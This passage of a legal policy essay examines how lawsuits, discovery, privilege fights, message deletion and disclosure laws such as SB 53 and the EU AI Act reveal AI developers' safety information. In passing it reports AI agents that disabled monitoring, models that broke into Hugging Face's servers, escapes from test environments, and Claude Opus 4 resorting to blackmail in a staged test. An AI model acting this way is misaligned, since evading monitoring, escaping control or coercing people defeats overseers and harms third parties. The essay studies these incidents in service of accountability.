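Kang's ruling still helped the plaintiffs. Berman (2026) explains in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* that Meta had kept versions of its research from before the lawyers' advice but had not produced all of them. Kang ordered Meta to produce the rest, which let the plaintiffs compare the texts and see the changes. He added that his reasoning would fail if the earlier versions turned out not to exist.

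The D.C. Court of Appeals declined to overturn Williams's orders in July 2026. It held only that she had made no "clear and indisputable error", according to U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026), so it did not settle which judge was right. Kang's approach is easier to defend on the evidence, because he considered sworn statements from the employees that Williams had declined to consider. But it depends on the company keeping its drafts, and it leaves the public without the best evidence of why the research changed.

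A month later, five days before Meta settled the states' case against it, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers suggested another way around the privilege at trial. Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, was due to testify that the company's lawyers had pushed him to change his findings on virtual reality. According to the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026), she regarded a lawyer's comments on ongoing research as business advice, which privilege does not protect. She also said that even where a lawyer's message is privileged, a witness can describe what the report contained before the change.

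AI developers could try something similar by having lawyers hire the people who test a model for dangerous abilities. A December 2025 ruling suggests a limit. Music publishers suing Anthropic planned to use their own tests of Claude as evidence, and the judge made them hand over every prompt and answer their witnesses had used, including failed attempts. *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking.'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026), written by lawyers who represent companies in such disputes, quotes the judge's reasoning that whoever supplies the numerator must let the other side "discover the denominator." By that reasoning, a developer that defended itself with reassuring tests commissioned by its lawyers would probably have to reveal the worrying ones too. If it kept all the tests out of the case, they might stay privileged.

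### Deleting messages

The duty to keep evidence for an expected lawsuit covers chat messages. Google's chat system deleted many one-on-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned on the history setting. When Google was sued over its app store, it let employees decide which chats to save. The plaintiffs became suspicious because Google produced so few chats.

Three federal judges have criticized the practice.

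| Case | What the judge concluded | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| App store: Judge James Donato, 2023 | Google intended to keep the chats from being used in litigation | Google paid some of the plaintiffs' legal costs, and jurors could assume that the lost chats would have hurt its case |
| Search: Judge Amit Mehta, 2024 | Google went to surprising lengths to avoid leaving a paper trail | None |
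| Advertising technology: Judge Leonie Brinkema, 2025 | Google systematically disregarded its duty to keep evidence | None, because other evidence had already proved the main claims |

Google lost all three cases even though it had deleted chats. Nobody can know what the missing chats would have added to the evidence, and two of the three judges imposed no penalty for the deletion. In February 2023, Google changed its policy to save the chats of employees involved in litigation.

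Federal judges can punish a company for losing electronic evidence only if it failed to take reasonable steps to keep the evidence and nobody can restore or replace it. If a judge finds that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the penalty can be as harsh as automatically losing the case. The New York Times and other publishers want a lesser penalty against OpenAI for deleting ChatGPT conversations.

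OpenAI has made a similar accusation against xAI. In a suit that xAI and X brought over Apple's use of ChatGPT, OpenAI (2026) submitted a sworn statement from xAI's former chief financial officer. He said senior leaders communicated almost exclusively through the messaging app Signal, Elon Musk set messages between the two of them to disappear within a week, and executives used shorter limits for more sensitive subjects. He did not recall being told to preserve documents, although xAI was already in litigation with OpenAI.

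The witness now works for OpenAI, which gives him a reason to help its case. But his account is specific, and in 2022 a Delaware judge concluded that people close to Musk had probably let relevant Signal messages auto-delete during his dispute with Twitter. In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2026) ordered xAI and X to produce relevant documents from Musk's accounts at Tesla and SpaceX and held that his other text and XChat accounts were also relevant, but the order cannot recover anything that no longer exists.

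Opponents can sometimes find a copy of a document they assumed was gone. OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever had to give Musk's lawyers a memo that was publicly known only to be "self-deleting". The lawyers learned that a copy existed when they questioned him under oath, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025).

The duty to preserve covers only material relevant to the lawsuit, so a copyright suit doesn't require a developer to keep messages about whether a model can help design a pathogen. Someone worried about loss of control would therefore want a person who might plausibly sue over an incident to send the company a preservation letter on that subject soon after it happens.

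### Writing less and studying less

Companies can keep information out of litigation by never writing it down. Mehta thought Google had learned from earlier antitrust cases and trained its employees, "rather effectively", not to create bad evidence. Lawyers give such advice openly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supported Meta in the D.C. appeal, cites guidance titled "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell" and a manual that recommends telling managers to stop writing memos about a dispute.

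Some of this advice makes records more accurate. An engineer who writes "this is negligence" after one bad test is giving a legal opinion they may not be qualified to give. But engineers who learn to avoid alarming words may also write warnings so mild that no director notices them.

Narrowing a study is usually lawful as well. Kuhl held that lawyers' advice on the direction of future research, and on whether to publish the results, stays privileged as long as the company does not destroy evidence or conceal it in the lawsuit. Plaintiffs may still point out to jurors that the company changed a study or never published it. They can look for proposals with no final report, canceled contracts with outside researchers, and tests that the company ran on one model but not the next. They can also ask the researchers under oath what research they had wanted to do.

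Courts can't make a company produce a study it never did, but skipping the study doesn't necessarily protect the company from liability. In California, a manufacturer must warn of risks that were "known or knowable" when it sold the product, so a developer that avoided an obvious test may still be liable. Punitive damages, however, generally depend on what managers actually knew, so a company that never tested may avoid them even if it has to compensate the people injured.

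### Does fear of lawsuits reduce safety research?

The Chamber argues that companies will seek less candid advice if they can't predict whether judges will respect privilege. Many executives make a broader claim, that companies will study fewer dangers if plaintiffs can use the results. The four Meta documents are direct evidence for this, since researchers described in them how lawyers tried to limit specific studies because of specific lawsuits. The Washington Post reported in September 2025 that after Frances Haugen's leak, Meta's lawyers suggested that researchers studying sensitive subjects involve lawyers or describe their findings more vaguely.

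This shows that fear changes research, but not that it reduces the amount done. Meta told the Post that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. That figure doesn't show how many proposals Meta turned down or weakened. The leak also complicates the argument. A company that feared only leaks would have similar reasons to write less, and no court rule on discovery would change that.

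The best evidence on the other side comes from hospitals, which face frequent malpractice suits. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, surveyed more than 400 hospital staff responsible for risk and patient safety for *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013). She found that hospitals had become more open about errors despite the threat of lawsuits, and that many used suits to find problems their own reporting systems had missed. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that after the University of Michigan's hospitals adopted a policy of admitting errors and offering compensation, new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month for every 100,000 patient visits. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop.

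Police departments are a less encouraging example. Schwartz found that most departments made little effort to learn from suits, partly because cities often paid the damages from a separate budget. Her later paper, *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (2012), described a few departments that reviewed suits systematically and found misconduct that civilian complaints had not revealed.

Like hospitals, AI developers employ people to look for dangers. Some of hospitals' internal safety reviews are legally protected, but most of developers' reviews have no equivalent protection. Developers also have recent reason to be cautious, since California's attorney general used OpenAI's own report on agents that had disabled monitoring as evidence against the company. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic both published damaging accounts of incidents in 2026 while facing many lawsuits. On this evidence, litigation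 probably makes companies more careful about what they write and who reads it, without stopping most safety research. Lawmakers could reduce that effect by requiring certain tests, so that companies could not skip them to avoid creating evidence.

### Arbitration clauses in user agreements

OpenAI's terms for American consumers require private arbitration for most disputes and ban class actions. Users can opt out only within 30 days of opening an account or of a change to the arbitration terms. An arbitrator usually allows much less discovery than a judge. The Supreme Court ruled in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that federal law generally requires courts to enforce consumer arbitration agreements, including their bans on class actions. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms, by contrast, sent disputes to courts in San Francisco.

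At a Senate hearing in September 2025, a mother who had sued Character Technologies over her son's self-harm testified that the company had forced the family into arbitration. She said it relied on terms that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that limited its liability to $100. The company denied asserting that limit.

Families have several ways to contest an arbitration clause. Minors in California can usually cancel a contract they signed, and people who never accepted the terms, such as the families of people a user attacked, generally aren't bound by them. State attorneys general aren't bound either. The Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that a worker's arbitration agreement did not stop a federal agency from suing his employer. An adult user who was harmed directly has the weakest position, and it matters which version of the terms they accepted and whether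 the deadline to opt out has passed.

These user agreements affect customers, while the clauses SpaceX adopted affect its shareholders, so someone who uses Grok and owns SpaceX stock could be subject to both.

### Trade secrets and legitimate reasons for secrecy

AI companies often object that a document would reveal a trade secret. In federal court, that is a reason to restrict who sees the document, but it does not automatically justify withholding it. The company must show that the information is secret and that disclosure could be harmful. The other side must then show that the information is relevant and necessary.

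In 1985, a federal judge in Delaware ordered Coca-Cola to disclose its secret formula to lawyers and independent experts working for some of its bottlers, because the dispute was about whether Diet Coke counted as Coca-Cola under their contracts. Coca-Cola refused to comply. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), a California appeals court ruled that people injured in a crash could not obtain a tire company's rubber formula, because they had not shown they needed it to prove their case.

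The Bridgestone ruling would help a developer keep a model's weights from a family suing over self-harm. It would help much less in withholding test results, because they are usually the best evidence of what the company knew. A score showing that a model encouraged self-harm in 4% of test conversations also reveals little about how to build the model. Opponents can weaken a trade-secret claim by showing that the company already described the information in a published report, or gave it to investors or outside testers who had no duty to keep it confidential.

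Secrecy is easier to justify when publication could hurt someone other than the company, as with prompts that reliably get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Publishing test questions can also ruin the test, since future models may learn the answers in training.

Users' personal conversations also need protection. OpenAI (2025) called the order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a federal trial court, and stressed that those users had no chance to object.

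The best remedy in all these situations is to separate dangerous or private details from facts about the company. An independent expert can inspect the prompts and report how often they worked, when the company found out, and who approved the release. Those facts would help a court or the public judge the company without helping an attacker.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Companies can use discovery as well as resist it. In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized its restructuring. One was Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees that had worked on California's AI safety law, SB 53. Another was the Midas Project, a watchdog with one full-time employee.

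*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that OpenAI asked the Midas Project to identify all its funders and how much each had given, and to hand over its documents and communications about OpenAI's governance. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, former employee and congressional office he had talked to about the restructuring. A sheriff's deputy delivered OpenAI's subpoenas to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, during dinner. OpenAI wanted his private communications about SB 53, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025).

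Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode had supported Musk in the lawsuit without fully disclosing its funding, and OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He described subpoenas as a standard way of gathering information and said OpenAI had commented on SB 53 but not opposed it (The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). Encode had filed a brief backing some of Musk's arguments, so asking about Musk's money was reasonable. Kwon's explanation does not justify asking for communications about a state bill, which had little to do with whether OpenAI had broken promises to Musk. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the tactics didn't "seem great".

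A magistrate judge had allowed OpenAI some discovery about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company, but in August 2025 he said he was reconsidering because of how much OpenAI was trying to "drive through this opening". Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that the judge then blocked further discovery about the offer for the time being. That order did not decide whether the nonprofits had to comply with their subpoenas, and in October OpenAI served another on the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

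A group that receives such a subpoena in a federal case can send written objections, normally within 14 days. It then doesn't have to produce anything unless a judge orders it to. Encode told OpenAI it would hand over nothing because Musk did not fund the group, and by October 10 OpenAI had not replied. Groups can also argue that the First Amendment protects their internal political communications and supporter lists. If the demand was unreasonable, they can ask the judge to make the company pay their costs.

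Objecting may still require a lawyer. Encode found one who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands of dollars or more. Johnston avoided handing over most of what OpenAI wanted, but every insurer he approached for legal coverage turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute. The greater danger for outside oversight is that confidential sources will stop talking. The Midas Project had relied on conversations with former OpenAI employees. Shareholders and attorneys general also depend on former employees when they have no internal documents to cite.

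## Whether lawsuits can stand in for regulation

Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of AI models, so injured people, shareholders and state attorneys general use older laws against developers. Some legal scholars think such lawsuits can do much of a regulator's work. Others expect them to fail for the most serious risks, because those may injure nobody until it is too late for a lawsuit to help.

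### The case for lawsuits

Congress relies on private plaintiffs to enforce many of its laws, including those on job discrimination and competition. These plaintiffs need a company's records as much as an agency would, so Diego Zambrano, in *Discovery as Regulation* (2020), compares discovery to an agency's power to issue subpoenas. Judges often ask whether discovery costs too much for the amount of money at stake. Zambrano would have them compare its costs and benefits with those of an agency investigation.

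One of Zambrano's examples is a shareholder suit over executive pay at Disney. Disney won, but discovery produced more than 9,000 pages of transcripts and business records, and Zambrano credits it with changing how Disney and other companies ran their boards. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), a former lifeguard sued over sexual harassment, probably for no more than tens of thousands of dollars. Discovery showed that the city had failed to publicize its harassment policy among employees. After she won in the Supreme Court, employers across the country adopted new policies and training. Zambrano acknowledges that legal costs and bad publicity may explain some of these changes, and that many expensive cases bring no such benefit.

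Roy Shapira (2018) examines what journalists learn from lawsuits in *Law as Source*. He studied the winners of the Pulitzer Prize for investigative reporting from 1995 to 2015 and found that legal documents had played a crucial role in more than half. The Boston Globe, for example, exposed the Catholic Church's cover-up of child abuse partly through internal Church documents in court files. However, the legal documents Shapira counted include regulators' reports, so his finding doesn't show that private lawsuits could replace regulators.

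Shapira's *Corporate Law, Retooled* (2021) makes a similar argument about shareholder inspection. Suits to inspect company records increased thirteenfold from 1981–1994 to 2004–2018. Delaware's courts had made it harder for shareholders to get a case past a motion to dismiss, and Shapira argues that giving shareholders access to directors' emails restored the deterrent. Delaware took most of that access away in 2025.

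In the boldest proposal, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Gabriel Weil (2024) argues for governing AI mainly through tort law, which lets people sue for compensation when someone injures them. Ordinary compensation can't deter a catastrophe, because the developer would go bankrupt long before paying in full. Weil would therefore have courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe.

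Suppose an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Jurors decide that using the system also created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion (0.002 × $1 trillion), so each of the 100 plaintiffs would receive an extra $20 million.

The punitive damages would be 200 times the plaintiffs' compensation. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of even ten times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and courts usually also require malice or recklessness. Weil recognizes these obstacles and would prefer legislatures to set the new rules in advance, so even the most ambitious case for lawsuits depends on new legislation.

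All these arguments rest on four assumptions:

- someone has a legal claim
- the company has useful records, and a court can understand them
- the records come out soon enough to matter
- disclosure, or the prospect of it, changes what companies do

### Harms without a plaintiff

Hugging Face might have a claim against OpenAI because OpenAI's models broke into its servers. But if a model escapes from a test environment and engineers shut it down before it reaches anyone else, no outsider has an injury to sue over. Many of the 80-plus losses of control that OpenAI reportedly admitted to California may have been contained this way.

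Weil concedes that his plan would work badly if few smaller accidents came before a catastrophe, though he sees no strong reason to expect that. The Hugging Face attack, a serious warning that killed nobody, supports his view on loss of control. His plan is harder to defend for biological weapons, because the first successful misuse of a model could itself be the catastrophe.

The threat of a lawsuit can also make a company more reckless. Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a developer expecting a judgment it can't pay has little to lose by taking further risks. It might rush out a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

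Weil would reduce this danger by requiring developers to buy liability insurance, with stricter requirements for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find affordable insurance nor raise enough capital of its own could not deploy the model. He admits that this is partly regulation. The insurance requirement would give insurers a reason to demand safety tests before a release, but they would not have to publish what they learned.

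The documents a lawsuit reveals also depend on who sues. Zambrano considers private plaintiffs well placed to ask for the right documents, because many are employees, customers or competitors. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, fits that description, but his lawsuit was about the company's structure and produced few technical records. Shareholders may have even less interest in safety. *Amoral Drift* argues that the employees and technology companies with large stakes in AI startups push those startups toward profit. At OpenAI, many of the people with inspection rights would lose money if a damaging document became public.

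### Explaining the records to a jury

Jurors could easily misread the results of a safety test. If they heard that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of one staged scenario, they might think it often blackmailed customers.

Expert witnesses can explain what such a score means, but Ramakrishnan doubts that plaintiffs will always find one. Former employees of the large developers founded many of the leading independent testing organizations, and some probably still own shares in their old employers. These organizations also need permission from developers to test the developers' models, so their staff have a strong reason not to testify against developers.

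Weil replies that jurors hear from both sides' experts and know how the system failed, whereas a regulator has to estimate the risks beforehand. This is a good answer when jurors are asked why a chatbot encouraged a particular person to harm himself. It is less convincing for his own proposal, because jurors, like regulators, would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. In the drug trial example, lowering the estimate from 0.2% to 0.02% would reduce the punitive damages from $2 billion to $200 million.

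Ramakrishnan suggests that when a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging suicide, the plaintiff should be able to take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. More families would probably win, but their lawyers would have less need to find out what the company knew. Strict liability, which Weil favors, could also reduce that need, because a developer would have to pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. The punitive damages he proposes would give lawyers more reason to investigate, because they would make tests for catastrophic risks relevant to ordinary injury cases.

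### How long disclosure takes

| Information | Date of the document or event | Became public | How | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R.J. Reynolds report "Lung Cancer - Smoking Studies", which the company had withheld as privileged | 1955 | 1998 | Minnesota's lawsuit | 43 years |
| Brown & Williamson memo calling nicotine addictive | 1963 | 1994 | Leak | 31 years |
| National data on opioid shipments | 2006–2012 | July 2019 | Newspapers' court motions | 6½ to 13½ years |
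| Meta's Project Mercury | 2020 | November 2025 | Court brief | About 5 years |
| Richard Sackler's testimony about OxyContin | August 2015 | Early 2019 | Leak | About 3½ years |
| Meta staff's warnings about AI companions | Early 2024 | January 2026 | Court filing | About 2 years |
| Instagram's body-image research | March 2020 | September 2021 | Leak | 18 months |
| OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack | July 2026 | July 21, 2026 | OpenAI's announcement | Less than 3 weeks |
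| OpenAI's internal messages about the attack | From July 2026 | None known by December 5, 2026 | – | More than 4 months so far |

The fastest disclosure through a court took about two years. At that pace, a warning written when OpenAI launched GPT-4o would have become public after the company removed the model from ChatGPT.

These figures probably make disclosure look faster than it usually is, because the table leaves out documents that never became public. The Hugging Face attack was also unusual because the victim could detect the intrusion and announce it. If the models had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the company could have taken much longer to tell anyone.

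### Deterrence before anyone sues

Defenders of lawsuits can fairly answer the concern about delay by pointing out that a company expecting a lawsuit may fix a problem before anyone files one. Weil thinks this expectation matters more than the damages courts eventually award. Discovery can also change a company well before the public sees anything. Zambrano quotes a New York lawyer who learned enough while defending a product liability case to tell the chief executive that the company's safety and quality-control systems "were a mess."

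AI companies expect lawsuits. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation." That warning doesn't show how Anthropic will respond. A developer can reduce its legal risk by making its models safer, but also by investigating and disclosing less. Ramakrishnan considers the second response especially dangerous because society depends on developers to discover what their models can do.

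Zambrano accepts that nobody can easily measure how much discovery adds to deterrence. His theory also fits AI imperfectly, because it is mainly about laws that Congress wrote for private plaintiffs to enforce, and Congress has written no such law on the safety of frontier models.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) treats tort law as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate. This is easier to defend than Weil's position, because lawsuits are slow and some harms have no plaintiff. Weil objects that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, so regulators can't write adequate safety rules. He may be right, but a government can require a developer to report that a model has escaped without knowing how to make the model safe.

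### Laws that require disclosure

California, New York and the European Union have all adopted laws that require developers to disclose safety information without waiting for a lawsuit.

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Who sees the information | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | The public sees the framework and model reports, with redactions; state officials see incident reports | $1 million per violation |
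| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Much the same as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 | Test models for systemic risks, reduce those risks, keep technical records and report serious incidents | Mainly the European Commission, which must protect confidential information | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

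SB 53's main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. But a loss of control normally counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, which helps explain why the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

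The European Commission can demand a developer's documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to source code. It can also restrict a model or order it withdrawn from the European market. Neither state law gives officials a comparable power to inspect models.

The EU act has a gap too, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could therefore argue that the act did not apply to the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Officials must also keep trade secrets confidential, so an inspection could make a model safer without telling the public much about what was wrong with it.

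### Checking whether published claims are true

Lawsuits are still useful under these laws because a developer can publish a false or incomplete report. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek penalties, but would usually need internal records to prove that a statement was false.

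Suppose a developer publishes a framework saying that the company tests every model for the ability to escape before employees use it. An investigative subpoena or discovery could show that managers skipped the test for two models. Without the published promise, it would be harder to prove that the company misled anyone. Investors could use the same evidence in a securities suit if the false statement affected the share price.

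Reports to regulators may also help plaintiffs get documents sooner. Discovery in securities cases normally stops while a motion to dismiss is pending, but Zambrano notes that some judges have let investors see documents the company had already given to the Securities and Exchange Commission, reasoning that producing them again was not an undue burden. Investors in an AI developer could make that argument about incident reports sent to California, even though the public can't request them from the state.

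### Proposals to strengthen the private routes

#### Wider inspection rights

In *An Overlooked Cost of Delaware's Corporate Law Overhaul* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Shapira argued against narrowing shareholders' inspection rights, a month before Delaware did so. He wrote that lawyers usually draft board minutes after the meeting, whereas emails show what directors were thinking at the time. The existing law also gave boards a reason to write detailed minutes, because a company with good minutes could usually keep its emails private. He feared that after the change, boards would write minutes that were little more than an agenda.

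Shapira would have let judges keep deciding which emails a shareholder needs. To discourage pointless disputes, he would make companies pay the shareholder's legal costs if they refused a demand without justification, and shareholders pay the company's costs if their claims had no merit. This could work well for pension funds. But someone with one Anthropic share might not dare to sue, since even the small company in the Keesling case expected a lawsuit to cost more than $300,000.

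*Realigning Stockholder Inspection Rights* (2022) proposes allowing discovery at the pleading stage of a derivative suit, when the judge is still deciding whether the case can proceed. Shareholders of an AI company could then obtain engineers' messages and test results that Delaware's closed list of records open to inspection excludes, depending on how much discovery the judge allowed.

#### Limits on sealing

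Plaintiffs often agree to secrecy too easily because, as *Corporate Law, Retooled* explains, they bear the cost of fighting for disclosure while the public gets much of the benefit. Judges therefore have good reason to question a protective order or a request to seal even when both sides support it.

Shapira distinguishes keeping a settlement amount secret from keeping all discovery documents secret. A family could reasonably insist on keeping the amount secret without hiding a safety problem from other users. Texas's rule, which can cover unfiled documents about a danger that has not yet injured anyone, would be a useful model for AI cases if it had an exception for dangerous technical details.

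#### Duties to keep evaluation records

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that better documentation of how developers manage risk would make AI safer and reduce costs. It also argues that voluntary safety standards already have legal force, because American courts judge negligence against reasonable practice. A developer that ignored a widely accepted standard could therefore have trouble defending itself in a negligence suit.

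Current record-keeping rules are limited. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the original for five years. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers to keep old versions of a model's technical documentation for ten years after the model's release. Neither clearly requires a developer to keep everything an expert would need to repeat a test.

A better rule would cover the full record of every major safety test, including abandoned ones, from the prompts to the exact model version. The duty would begin when the company ran the test, whether or not anyone expected a lawsuit. The rule would also raise fewer privacy concerns than the order to preserve ChatGPT conversations, because most test transcripts contain no personal messages from customers. Of these proposals, this one would probably help the most people, since regulators and outside experts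 need the same records as plaintiffs.

#### Fewer lawsuits in return for certification

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes relying less on lawsuits. Private bodies authorized by the government would certify developers that chose to take part. In return, those developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misused their models. This system could catch problems before anyone was hurt, but people injured by misuse would lose a way to obtain internal documents. The public would be better informed only if the certifiers had to publish their findings.

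#### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it does not specifically protect someone who goes to a journalist. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, proposed broader protection, including for contractors.

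California's law also requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting system and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A shareholder could request those reports under Delaware law if directors had received them in connection with a board decision. Directors who ignored them would find it harder to claim that nobody had warned them.
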